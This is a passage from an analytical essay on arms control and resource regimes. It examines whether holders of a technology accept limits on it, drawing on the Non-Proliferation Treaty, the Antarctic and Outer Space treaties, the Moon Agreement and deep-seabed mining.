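| 20 | 16 | Too much, so the powers leave it out and may punish it | India, Pakistan |

To satisfy the last row, a single offer would have to be worth 13 to every member, including those that would have signed without one. Separate deals require less in total. For example, when South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium, the United States stopped the sale by threatening to cut off fuel and equipment for a reactor and promising to keep its troops in South Korea.

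A member may also sign and cheat. It gains z − c from arming, but if inspectors catch it, it loses the reward a and suffers a penalty s. It complies if the chance of being caught, multiplied by a + s, is at least z − c. A state in the middle row with a reward of 3 and a penalty of 9 complies only if that chance is at least 50 per cent.

Verdier treats the nuclear powers as one player and deliberately leaves out how they come to act together, which is the step needed to judge whether a second holder mattered.

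### Superpower collusion

Scholars had described the non-proliferation treaty either as a bargain that most states wanted or as a cartel that the superpowers imposed. In a 2015 article, Coe and Vaynman argue that the treaty needs both the bargain and the coercion. A few states will want the bomb on any terms, so somebody has to coerce them, and the superpowers can do this only if the great majority comply willingly.

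Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a world with few nuclear states is worth 40 a year to each superpower, and that holding back one determined state costs 5. A superpower acting alone will hold back at most eight such states, and two sharing the cost will hold back at most 16. If 30 states need holding back, both superpowers give up. Cooperation also matters because a superpower that arms its own clients with nuclear weapons undoes the other's work. Each would like to keep that option while the other gives it up, so neither gives it up without a deal. Coe and Vaynman call the deal collusion because the two superpowers reached it in private, sometimes disguised it, and left certain other states worse off.

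They think the superpowers could have pushed a treaty through as early as the 1950s. But until well into the 1960s, each saw advantages in letting selected client states have nuclear weapons. After France defied the United States inside NATO and China broke with the Soviet Union, both superpowers concluded that the disadvantages of a nuclear-armed client outweighed the advantages.

Coe and Vaynman documented collusion in the negotiations and compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when a state failed to join the treaty or broke it. They looked for joint pressure on such states, and for cases where one superpower passed up the chance to help a country that the other was pressing. The data support the theory, and Coe and Vaynman infer that the regime substantially reduced the spread of the bomb, where earlier studies had found little effect. A well-known case fits the pattern. In August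 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert, Moscow told Washington, and pressure from several governments, including the United States, prevented the test.

Other cases fit less well. The Soviet Union declined to criticise India's 1974 test, partly because a nuclear India might balance China, and after 1979 it was willing to tolerate an Indian attack on Pakistan's nuclear plants. Washington meanwhile played down Pakistan's programme because it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. Nuti concludes that both superpowers pursued non-proliferation only when they had nothing more urgent to deal with. This weakens the claim that they colluded steadily, although a cartel can still benefit its members when they sometimes break its rules.

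### Did parity drive the change?

More importantly, Nuti doubts that French and Chinese disobedience changed the superpowers' policy. As long as Soviet weapons could not reach American cities, the United States could safely put missiles in Europe and even let allies share control of them. Once Soviet weapons could reach those cities, a war started by an ally's decision might destroy the United States, so central control became urgent. The crises over Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962 made the danger plain. For Nuti, the non-proliferation treaty was partly a by-product of this wider effort to make the Cold War safe.

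Parity cannot have caused the IAEA's creation, because the agency predates any reliable Soviet ability to strike the United States. Mutual vulnerability fits the NPT, as Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND argue. Strict parity fits less well, because the United States still had about three times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1968, and the Soviet Union drew level in land-based intercontinental missiles only around 1970.

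The fate of the multilateral force is a sharper test. Washington kept promoting the plan through 1963 and most of 1964, though it should have dropped it after the Cuban crisis if vulnerability had been enough. President Johnson backed away in December 1964, two months after China's first test and while a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, was reviewing how to stop further spread. *The Outlook for the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Gibbons, 2021) also identifies China's test as the event that made the fear of many more nuclear states acute. European disagreement about the force also played a part, so the timing only suggests that Washington was reacting to potential holders as much as to its main rival. In 1963 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had expected eight more states to have the bomb within ten years, including Sweden, Australia and Japan.

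*Into the bargain* reverses Nuti's order, arguing that the easing of American-Soviet relations was more a result of the treaty diplomacy than its cause. It also argues that Johnson dropped the multilateral force partly to quiet domestic opposition to the Vietnam War. The sequence of events is at least compatible with the first claim. On 1 July 1968, the day the NPT opened for signature, Johnson announced that the two governments would start talks on limiting their own missiles. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August delayed those talks until November 1969.

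Parity better explains the limits that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted on their own weapons. The SALT agreements of May 1972 froze the number of each side's long-range missile launchers for five years, and a companion treaty limited each side to two missile defence sites. Both countries were already building such defences, so the treaty restricted something they both wanted. It came 15 years after the IAEA was founded and four years after the NPT was signed, when the two sides were close to equal in strength. The United States left the treaty in 2002, when Russia was much weaker.

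The 1963 test ban is a partial exception to this pattern. It barred the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water when the American arsenal was still several times larger than the Soviet one. But the three countries gave up little, since they could go on testing underground.

A treaty to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons needed Soviet agreement mostly because the Soviet Union had become a possible supplier. While the United States was the only holder, it could restrict access by domestic law and by buying up uranium, without the agreement of any hostile government. After the Soviet test in 1949, American restrictions could do little unless Moscow applied the same ones. Limits on the two countries' own arsenals came later, and rough parity seems to have mattered more for those.

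### The charge of discrimination

India made the strongest case against the treaty. In 1965 the General Assembly had asked for a treaty with "an acceptable balance" of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. Indian diplomats argued that the drafts lacked this balance because they stopped poor countries from making a first bomb while letting rich countries with thousands of bombs build more. They saw the spread of bombs to new countries and the growth of existing arsenals as the same problem. India abstained when the Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 and has never joined. According to research Nuti cites, Indian criticism irritated Moscow above all because it might give West Germany an excuse to refuse too.

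The usual reply is that most governments signed on the same terms. The treaty's membership grew from 46 countries to 91 by 1975, and Carnegie Endowment's *Grand Nuclear Bargain* (2000) puts it at 187 by the 2000 review conference. Only India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are now outside it. Signing under pressure is weak evidence of fairness, as Gavin's work on American coercion suggests. But for many countries the main benefit was that the treaty bound their neighbours, and this depended little on the great powers keeping their promises. The Swedish prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the Americans in 1963 that Sweden could build a bomb quickly and had no wish to, but that much depended on whether West Germany got one. A treaty that bound West Germany therefore benefited Sweden considerably, regardless of how many missiles the superpowers had.

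The members without weapons also lost some leverage in 1995, when the conference required by Article X extended the treaty indefinitely and they could no longer threaten to let it lapse. Since then, the review conference has been their only regular opportunity to press the five on disarmament.

France and China stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for 24 years, although Verdier notes that its makers had given them an open invitation to join as nuclear powers. They would have given up little by joining, as the treaty would have recognised their weapons. Both rejected it as an American-Soviet arrangement and joined only in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The treaty thus worked for more than two decades without two of the five states it allowed to have nuclear weapons.

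### The suppliers in London

India built its 1974 device with foreign help that it had promised to use peacefully, and it called the explosion peaceful. The treaty did not bind India, which was not a member. The gap was in the trade rules, which let exporters sell to a non-member as long as the particular plant was under safeguards. The buyer could learn from that plant and use the knowledge elsewhere.

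In 1975, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting in London to close the gap. France had refused to join the NPT, so the meetings included a holder that the treaty did not. The governments that needed persuading were mostly American allies. *Inter-Continental Rebellion* (2026) studies why France, Canada and West Germany sold sensitive technology to Asian buyers through the 1970s despite the growing risk.

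The superpowers got some help from facing little competition, as Gheorghe's work on competition among suppliers would predict. According to Verdier, they were almost the only sources of nuclear fuel until 1977, and they used this to demand that even countries outside the treaty accept safeguards on all their nuclear plants. That removed most of the advantage of staying out.

The IAEA later discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while a member in good standing, and drew up a stricter agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. The agreement is voluntary, and about 140 states have it in force.

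### From two powers to three

The non-proliferation regime has already survived one change in the number of great powers. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland find in *A subtle call to greatness* that, contrary to what many people expected, American interest in non-proliferation grew after the Cold War, because countries that wanted the bomb could no longer play one superpower off against the other.

That advantage has been shrinking. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* describes how Russia and China, which once joined in sanctions on Iran and North Korea, came to shield both countries. Russia buys weapons from both for its war in Ukraine, and China buys Iranian oil. The United States contributed to the decline by abandoning the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a great power that shelters a hold-out adds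 to the burden it used to share with the others.

Limits on the holders themselves have fared worse. New START, the 2010 agreement that capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation three years before. The Quincy Institute had urged Washington to accept a Russian offer to keep to the limits for another year, and then to seek talks with Russia and China on equal caps for particular kinds of weapon. China has refused such talks, saying its arsenal is much smaller. It had about 600 warheads in 2025, by most outside estimates, and a freeze would have kept it at that level.

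Three-way limits are also harder in principle. Two rivals can both accept equal numbers of weapons. But if each of three rivals, A, B and C, wants as many weapons as the other two together, then A ≥ B + C and B ≥ A + C. Adding these gives 0 ≥ 2C, so C must have none, and the same reasoning applies to A and B. Equal caps for three can work only if none expects to face the other two at once, and American planners now worry about facing two rivals at once.

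The 2026 NPT review conference ended in New York on 22 May, after four weeks, without an agreed document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the main obstacle was a clause stating that Iran can never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the clause. Iran rejected it and objected that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime".

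Observers interpret the failure differently. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the habit of letting one regional dispute block all agreement, as disputes over the Middle East did in 2015 and Ukraine in 2022. BASIC, a London think tank, sees a deeper problem in governments increasingly treating the treaty's obligations as separable, when they were meant to support one another. Russia's foreign ministry, according to RIA Novosti (2026), does not regard the lack of an agreed document as a tragedy. Review conferences also failed to agree in 1980, 1990 and 2005, and no member left as a result, so the failures are better evidence about the bargain on disarmament than about whether countries will build the bomb. In November, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found members divided on disarmament, non-proliferation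 and peaceful uses.

Iran is the harder test. It was a treaty member without nuclear weapons when the United States and Israel, which both have them, bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, including plants that IAEA inspectors were monitoring. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The two countries attacked Iran again from February 2026. In September 2026 lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the treaty, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal* (2026). Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026), the Russian parliament's newspaper, cited Iran's Fars agency in reporting that Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said on 23 November that parliament would pass such a law quickly once the country's leaders decided.

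If Iran gives notice of withdrawal under Article X, the three months that follow would show whether the great powers can still act together. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003, and the Security Council took no action because China did not want to press its neighbour. Broad sanctions came only after North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, when Russia and China had better relations with Washington than they have now.

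## Do holders accept limits only on what they do not want? Antarctica, outer space and the deep seabed

The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five nuclear powers keep the weapons they relied on. Two other agreements of the period bound the United States and the Soviet Union more directly. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 bans military bases in Antarctica, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit. A sceptic would say that neither superpower gave anything up, because neither wanted an Antarctic base or an orbiting bomb. Others would say that each wanted to keep the option open but gave it up so that the other would too.

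Suppose a weapon costs 5 to build and is worth 2 to its owner. No sensible government would build it, so a ban changes nothing. If the weapon is worth 8 instead, each of two rivals gains 3 by building it. If each also loses 6 when the other builds, both end up at −3 without a ban, so a ban that returns them to zero leaves both better off. Each side then gives up a real gain of 3 to avoid a loss of 6.

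A government may also be unsure how much its rival values the weapon. It may value the weapon at only 2 but see a one in five chance that its rival values it at 8 and will build. A ban then saves it an expected loss of 1.2, and it loses nothing by signing. Two governments can both sign for this reason even if neither plans to build. Signatures therefore prove little about whether either government gave up something it wanted. The better evidence is what officials privately thought the banned thing was worth.

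### Antarctica

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica: Britain, New Zealand, Australia, Norway, France, Argentina and Chile. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped on the Antarctic Peninsula, and a large sector facing the Pacific was unclaimed. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims and made none themselves, but each reserved the right to make one later. Scientists from twelve countries worked in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, and the Soviet Union built its stations in the sector that Australia claimed.

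The twelve signed the treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959. Five of its articles do most of the work:

- Article I reserves the continent for peaceful purposes. It forbids military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, but lets armed forces transport and supply scientists.
- Article IV freezes the territorial dispute. Nothing that a country does while the treaty is in force strengthens or weakens a claim, and nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one.
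- Article V forbids nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste.
- Article VII lets each voting member send observers to any station or installation at any time, and obliges members to announce their expeditions in advance.
- Article IX sets up regular meetings. The original twelve always have a vote, and a country that joins later has one for as long as it does substantial research there, for example by running a station.

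The voting members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a measure. According to the National Science Foundation, which runs the American research programme, recommendations from their meetings bind the members once the participating governments ratify them.

American officials put a low value on the continent itself. At a National Security Council meeting in January 1956, President Eisenhower said he had no interest in reconnaissance there beyond what the scientists needed (State Department, *Memorandum of Discussion at the 272d Meeting of the National Security Council*, 1956). In 1957, Boggs sent the council's planners a draft policy that described Antarctica's strategic significance as apparently remote and its present economic value as little or none (*Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat*, 1957).

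The same draft recommended that the United States claim part of the continent, tentatively on 1 January 1959, partly to keep control in friendly hands and shut out "our most probable enemies". In June 1957 the council adopted a version of this policy; the government would announce its full claim once the research year was no longer an obstacle. But according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 328th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957), Eisenhower thought the country would probably need no permanent stations after 1958, and the defence secretary complained about the expense.

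The Joint Chiefs of Staff cared more, mainly about territory. The Navy was spending heavily at McMurdo, its main Antarctic base, in the sector New Zealand claimed. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958) records the worry of Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, that the United States might be "building a house on someone else's lot". Burke wanted a large American claim, and the Chiefs opposed an international regime, especially one that included the Soviet Union.

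Two weeks later the two departments discussed what a military ban would cover. Paul Daniels, the diplomat preparing the negotiations, promised that nobody meant to interfere with operations like the current ones, although American military units were running them. A general then proposed a narrower word than "demilitarization". The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958) shows Daniels accepting "non-militarization", which would rule out only purely military uses. Article I makes the same distinction, so the Navy could continue its existing operations.

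At the deciding meeting on 6 March 1958, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council (1958) that he had originally favoured a wide American claim and the exclusion of the Soviet Union. He had changed his mind because he saw no way to push the Soviets out without force, and because most of the other interested countries would not support excluding them. An American claim would also set off competing claims. A treaty that kept bases off the whole continent would meet what he considered the legitimate American aims.

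Burke replied that he doubted bases in Antarctica were feasible at all. The treaty's strongest opponent therefore also had the lowest opinion of the bases it would ban. Dulles agreed that nobody expected a military use soon, but recalled that nobody had seen much advantage in Alaska when the United States bought it. He thought military needs might arise in perhaps 25 years.

That comes close to the insurance example, since Dulles was giving up very little to rule out a danger that he considered distant. The United States did give up its plan for a claim, which the council had adopted nine months earlier and which had a target date. Moore (2009), in *A 'sort' of self-denial*, argues that many officials thought formalising a claim more important than the scientific and cooperative aims that the treaty achieved. The loss was still modest, because Article IV preserved whatever basis for a claim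 the country already had, and few people in the cabinet wanted to pay for the stations that a claim would need.

Soviet priorities were similar. The CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica* (1958), which American intelligence agencies prepared jointly that February, describes a Soviet scientific effort second only to the American one, with five bases and a sixth on the way. The agencies found no evidence of military interest beyond the possible military value of the data, and judged missile tests or submarine and aircraft bases possible but unlikely. They expected the Soviet Union to insist on equal status, to stay away from a conference if the United States had already made a territorial claim, and probably to attend if it had not. In May the American government invited the other eleven countries to a conference without making a claim, and the Soviet Union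 accepted a month later.

Soviet archives support the analysts on most points. *Soviet Antarctic plans after the International Geophysical Year* (Gan, 2009) reports that Moscow tried to cut back Antarctic research in 1958 while it weighed the proposals for an international regime, and that a leading polar scientist managed to limit the cuts. A government that planned to build bases would hardly have cut the expeditions that could prepare for them. But Gan's thesis, *Red Antarctic* (2009), concludes that the Soviets had no intention of leaving from the day they arrived.

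These records also bear on whether agreement has to wait for a second party. In 1948 the United States proposed joint administration of Antarctica to the seven claimants, without the Soviet Union, and the proposal failed. Ten years later, when there were Soviet stations in Antarctica, the United States accepted a treaty that covered everyone. The rival's arrival changed American policy, as the first view would predict, even though neither side had a weapon there. But the claimants' consent also mattered, and freezing their claims made it much easier for them to agree.

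The ban on nuclear explosions came closer to restricting something a holder wanted. Moore's *Particular generalisation* (2008) finds that the United States at first opposed the ban, hoping to keep the right to test, and credits the anti-nuclear movement of the time with getting it into the treaty. The American interest was real, since the Navy had secretly exploded three small nuclear weapons high above the South Atlantic in August and September 1958, north of the area the treaty would cover.

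Countries without the bomb had worried for some time. A historian at India's Ministry of External Affairs wrote in *Papers Prepared by the Historical Division on Antarctica* (1956) that the continent might be used for nuclear tests or for air and submarine bases. India tried to raise the question at the United Nations that year. At the 1959 conference Argentina pressed for the ban. The United States gave way, but at a convenient time, since all three nuclear powers had stopped all testing in late 1958 and the United States had other places to test if it wanted to resume.

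Article V did later cost the Americans some money. The Navy ran a small nuclear reactor at McMurdo from 1962 to 1972, which the treaty allowed because it produced power for a research station. After closing it, the Navy had to ship the reactor and thousands of tonnes of contaminated soil back to the United States.

The military and territorial terms have held for 65 years. The treaty has grown from 12 members to 58, of which 29 can vote. After Australia and France refused to ratify a 1988 convention that would have allowed regulated mining, the voting members added a ban on mining in 1991. From 2048 any of them can call a conference to review it. The ban is another limit on something that no member was doing. It may also prove to be one of Dulles's cases, because Russian ships have carried out seismic surveys that other governments suspect are a search for oil.

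The current disputes in Antarctica are about fishing and voting status. China and Russia have blocked new marine reserves for years in the commission that manages Antarctic fisheries. In 2024 the commission's members failed to renew a rule that spread the krill catch around the Antarctic Peninsula, and in 2025 the fleet reached its overall limit months early. Canada and Belarus have both applied for voting status, but Russia and China held up Canada's application and Western governments held up that of Belarus, so neither country had it after the annual meetings of 2024 and 2025. Fishing is one of the few profitable activities in Antarctica, and the members find it much harder to limit than the bases that nobody built.

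### Bombs in orbit

In October 1963 the UN General Assembly called on all states not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union had both already said that they would not. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Outer Space Treaty* describes the resolution as the forerunner of the 1967 treaty, which made the pledge legally binding. The treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and took effect that October.

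The limits on weapons are in Article IV, which forbids members to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the earth. On the Moon and other celestial bodies, it also forbids all weapons tests, military bases and military manoeuvres, though soldiers may take part in peaceful exploration (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Outer Space Treaty*).

The Outer Space Treaty still allows many military uses of space. The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* notes that nuclear-armed missiles may fly through space on their way to a target. Spy satellites and satellites that carry conventional weapons are also legal, and the treaty does not forbid countries from shooting down satellites from the ground.

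The treaty lets members visit each other's installations on the Moon after giving notice, but it gives nobody the right to inspect a satellite before launch or in orbit. The Joint Chiefs told the Senate in 1967 that they were still concerned about this. The Johnson administration accepted the lack of inspection because it thought the United States could detect a deployment big enough to matter, and a handful of hidden bombs would have changed little, as in Coe and Vaynman's point about large arsenals.

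A rough calculation shows why bombs in orbit were a poor way to attack anyone. A missile in a silo can hit a city on another continent about half an hour after the order, at any time of day. A bomb in low orbit circles the earth about 16 times a day, so it crosses Moscow's latitude 32 times, at different points along a circle about 22,500 kilometres around. If the bomb can steer 500 kilometres to either side as it comes down, each crossing has about a 1 in 22 chance of passing close enough to hit Moscow, which gives about 1.4 opportunities a day. A country would need about 34 bombs in orbit to always have one within half an hour of such an opportunity.

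Each of those bombs would also cost far more than a missile in the ground. Technicians could not repair it, an enemy could track it, and a fault might bring it down on the wrong country. In a speech in September 1962, well before the treaty, Roswell Gilpatric, then US deputy defence secretary, said that either superpower could put nuclear weapons in orbit but that it was "not a rational military strategy" for either.

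The sceptic is not entirely right about Article IV, because the American government also spent money on defences against orbital bombs. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted in 1961 that the rockets that had carried cosmonauts could carry other loads anywhere on earth. In 1962 McNamara ordered the Army to adapt a missile to shoot down satellites, and the Air Force had a second system working on a Pacific island by 1964. Both systems used nuclear warheads and were planned mainly to destroy orbital bombs.

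According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*, the Kennedy administration wanted the 1963 accord because Soviet bombs permanently in orbit would cause political problems. Voters might have demanded a response to such a weapon even though generals considered it inferior. So to remove a Soviet option, the United States gave up one of its own that it had already decided not to use.

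The Soviet Union's next move is better evidence for the sceptic. At a briefing on 3 November 1967, McNamara announced that the Soviets seemed to be developing a "fractional orbital" missile (LBJ Library, *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*, 1967). It would enter a low orbit and approach from an unexpected direction, below the view of some American radars. McNamara told reporters that the missile did not break the treaty, which had been in force for less than four weeks, because the warhead would come down before completing an orbit. The United States had examined the same idea years before and rejected it because such a missile carried less and was less accurate.

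The Soviet Union deployed 18 of these missiles from 1969. It had accepted a ban on bombs that stay in orbit while testing one that flew only part of an orbit, and it kept the version its generals wanted. China tested a similar system, with a gliding warhead, in 2021.

The history of spy satellites supports the same conclusion. In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed a declaration that would have banned the use of satellites for gathering intelligence. The United States had been photographing Soviet territory from space since 1960 and would not consider it. The Soviet Union got its own camera satellites working later in 1962 and dropped the demand in 1963, which cleared the way for the resolution on orbital bombs. Johnson personally wanted to establish the principle that space, unlike airspace, should be open to everyone's passage. Krasner also found no regime for remote sensing, which includes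 satellite photography.

The superpowers made a similar agreement in 1971, the seabed arms control treaty, which bars members from attaching nuclear weapons to the ocean floor more than 12 miles from the coast.

| Agreement | What holders gave up | What they kept | What they were doing when they signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | Bases, weapons tests, nuclear explosions, new territorial claims | Naval supply of research stations | Running research stations with military help |
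| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Nuclear weapons in orbit, bases on the Moon | Missiles, spy satellites, other weapons in orbit | Relying on missiles and spy satellites |
| Seabed arms control treaty (1971) | Nuclear weapons fixed to the seabed | Submarines with nuclear missiles | Sending such submarines on patrol |

In each row, nobody had started the forbidden activity, and the activity in the last column continued. The negotiators set limits that permitted existing practice.

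### When the forbidden thing becomes useful

Dulles's remark about Alaska suggests that these treaties face a harder test when a use that was worthless at signing gains value. In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a satellite that would carry a nuclear weapon to destroy other satellites. For that purpose, it would not matter that an orbital bomb has only 1.4 opportunities a day to strike Moscow, the limit that made such bombs useless against the city. When the United States exploded a nuclear weapon in space in 1962, the radiation disabled several of the very few satellites that existed. Thousands are now in low orbit, most of them American, and Russia depends on them much less than the United States does.

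On 24 April 2024 the Security Council voted on an American and Japanese resolution that reaffirmed Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty and called on states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit. Thirteen members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russian officials said Russia had no such plans and was still bound by the treaty. They objected that the resolution singled out weapons of mass destruction. The next month Russia proposed a ban on all weapons in space, which did not get enough votes.

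Each government was offering to ban what the other wanted. The United States opposed a general ban, and the following January President Trump ordered the military to develop interceptors in orbit that could destroy missiles soon after launch. These are part of a planned missile shield called Golden Dome, and the Space Force awarded the first contracts for prototypes in late 2025. The interceptors would carry no nuclear weapons, so the Outer Space Treaty allows them. Like orbital bombs, most of them would be over the wrong part of the earth at any moment, so the system would need many. In May 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system able to stop one or two missiles from a smaller country would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years.

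The 1972 agreement on missile defence prohibited the development, testing and deployment of space-based systems, including such interceptors, until the United States withdrew in 2002. The United States has never left the Outer Space Treaty, which restricts nothing it has wanted to deploy.

### Rules that came from states without the technology

The agreements above were mostly the work of the states they limited. From the late 1960s, poorer countries tried to write rules for technologies they did not have. They feared that a few rich states would take the minerals of the Moon and the deep ocean before anyone else could reach them. They argued that such places are the "common heritage of mankind", so everybody should have a say in managing them and share the proceeds.

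The Moon Agreement of 1979 applies this principle to the Moon and the other bodies of the solar system. Its members promise to set up an international regime for the Moon's resources when mining is about to become feasible, and to share the benefits fairly, with special regard for poorer countries. The United States helped draft the agreement and joined the consensus that approved it. American space enthusiasts then lobbied against it, arguing that no company would invest under such terms, and the government never signed.

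The Moon Agreement came into force in 1984 after five states had ratified it, and only 17 belong to it now. No country that has launched people on its own rockets has joined. Saudi Arabia left in January 2024, after signing the American-led Artemis Accords, a set of principles under which extracting resources does not in itself count as taking territory. About 60 states had signed the accords by the end of 2025. Nobody has yet mined the Moon, so the spacefaring states refused a limit on an activity that was still decades away.

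### The seabed in 1982

The dispute over the deep seabed was more serious because industry expected to profit sooner. Potato-sized nodules containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese cover parts of the deep Pacific floor. Several groups of Western companies invested in mining them during the 1970s, and one group raised about 800 tonnes in a 1978 trial. By the time governments finished the Law of the Sea Convention in 1982, several potential holders of the technology had working prototypes.

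Part XI of the convention placed the seabed beyond national limits under an International Seabed Authority, which would license miners and mine for itself through a company called the Enterprise. A company that wanted a licence had to propose an area large enough for two mines, and the Authority would choose one of the two sites to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries. The company also had to sell its mining technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy equivalent technology on the open market.

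Countries that mined nickel and cobalt on land wanted protection from the new competition, so Part XI capped production. In simplified form, the ceiling in a given year was

C = G₅ + 0.6 × G

G₅ is the growth in world nickel demand over the five years before commercial seabed mining began, and G is the growth since then. If demand rises by 30,000 tonnes a year, G₅ is 150,000 tonnes. In the tenth year of mining, G is 300,000 tonnes, and the ceiling is G₅ plus 60 per cent of G, or 330,000 tonnes. Mines on land would have the other 40 per cent of growth after seabed mining began, whatever the cost of their nickel. The ceiling was to last for 25 years, starting five years before commercial production began.

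President Reagan's government objected to nearly all of this, including the production limits and the compulsory sale of technology. It pointed out that the convention guaranteed the Soviet bloc three seats on the Authority's council and the United States none. It also objected that a conference could later change the mining rules by a three-quarters majority and bind countries that had voted against the change.

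In April 1982, 130 states voted for the convention and four, including the United States, voted against it. Britain and West Germany were among the 17 that abstained, and neither signed. The three governments had already passed national laws to license their own companies, and in 1984 they agreed with five other industrial states not to license overlapping sites.

The United States lost little by refusing, because it could take most of what it wanted from the convention without joining. Reagan announced in 1983 that the country would respect the rules on navigation and coastal waters, which its navy valued, and treat them as established custom. It rejected only the part that limited its companies. Coe and Vaynman's account of a great power pressing others into a treaty does not fit this case, because the great power was the hold-out and nobody could press it.

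The majority could refuse to recognize a company's title to a mine site, and banks might then not finance the mine. This legal doubt was a deterrent, but metal prices fell in the 1980s and made mining unattractive anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the doubt contributed.

### How the 1994 agreement changed the bargain

By 1990 it was clear that the convention would soon have enough members to take effect without the countries that were expected to pay for the Authority and do the mining. The UN secretary-general began informal talks on the terms that the industrial states had rejected. The talks led to an agreement in July 1994 that formally "implements" Part XI but in practice rewrites it.

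| Subject | Part XI as written in 1982 | After the 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners must sell it to the Enterprise if it cannot buy it elsewhere | The Enterprise buys it on the market or gets it through joint ventures |
| Production | A ceiling tied to nickel demand | No ceiling, and ordinary trade rules against subsidies |
| The Enterprise | Members lend it money and guarantee its debts for its first mine | Members have no duty to pay, and it starts with joint ventures |
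| Changes to the rules | Three-quarters of the members can eventually bind the rest | That procedure no longer applies |
| The council | No seat reserved for the United States | A seat for the largest economy, and small groups of interested states can block decisions |

Germany joined in 1994 and Britain in 1997. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved it or the convention. This outcome fits Krasner's finding that stronger states tend to get the terms they prefer. The poorer countries kept the principle of common heritage, the Authority and the reserved sites, but lost every term that would have been expensive for mining companies.

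The industrial states also accepted the remaining limits when nobody expected to mine for decades. That fits the sceptical reading, and recent American actions test it further. By 2025 demand for batteries and weapons had made the metals more attractive, and China dominated much of their processing. On 24 April President Trump signed an order to speed up permits for seabed mining under the American law of 1980, including in international waters. Five days later a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for a permit to mine in the Pacific.

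Congress had described the 1980 law as an interim measure until the country joined a treaty. The Authority's secretary-general and many member governments, including China's, objected that no state may license mining in the area except through the Authority. The United States replied, in effect, that it had never agreed to that. In July 2025 the Authority's council asked its legal commission to look into whether companies holding exploration contracts with the Authority were breaking their obligations. Other subsidiaries of The Metals Company hold such contracts, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga.

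In January 2026 the American agency in charge combined the exploration licence and the commercial permit in one procedure. The company promptly reapplied under it for an area of about 65,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Latvia. The Authority still had no finished code for commercial mining at the start of 2026, and about 40 of its members wanted a pause or a ban. Those members accept real restraint, but most have no company ready to mine. The clearest conflict is between the regime and a state that now expects to use the technology, but declined to join when its interest in mining was more a matter of principle than of money.

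### A use that a holder already relied on

None of these cases can fully separate the two readings, because in each one the holders gave up something that no one had started doing. A case in which a holder gave up a use it was relying on at the time would settle the matter. The holder's own records from just before the agreement would have to show that officials valued the use, planned to continue it, and had no good substitute.

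The Soviet fractional orbital missiles are nearly an exception, because the Soviet Union gave up a weapon it had deployed. In the SALT II treaty of 1979, it agreed to dismantle 12 of the 18 launchers and convert the rest for testing, and it had retired the system by 1983 although the United States never ratified the treaty. But the system had lost most of its power to surprise, because from 1970 American satellites could detect a missile launch whichever direction the missile then took.

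The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a stronger candidate for a limit on something holders wanted. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under it, many of them in service, and commanders on both sides had plans for using them. But both countries still had longer-range missiles and aircraft that could reach the same targets, and each gave up its missiles in return for the other doing the same. The treaty suggests that holders will give up something they use when a rival gives up the same thing, though it is not evidence of what a holder without a rival would do.

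Two programmes now under way could provide better evidence. The United States might put interceptors in orbit and later agree to remove them, or an American company might open a seabed mine that the government then places under the Authority's rules. In either case, a holder would have accepted limits on something with a budget, a workforce and political support. In the seabed case, no rival would have opened a mine first.

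## Will a steward hand over control it could keep? Internet naming, and satellites before it

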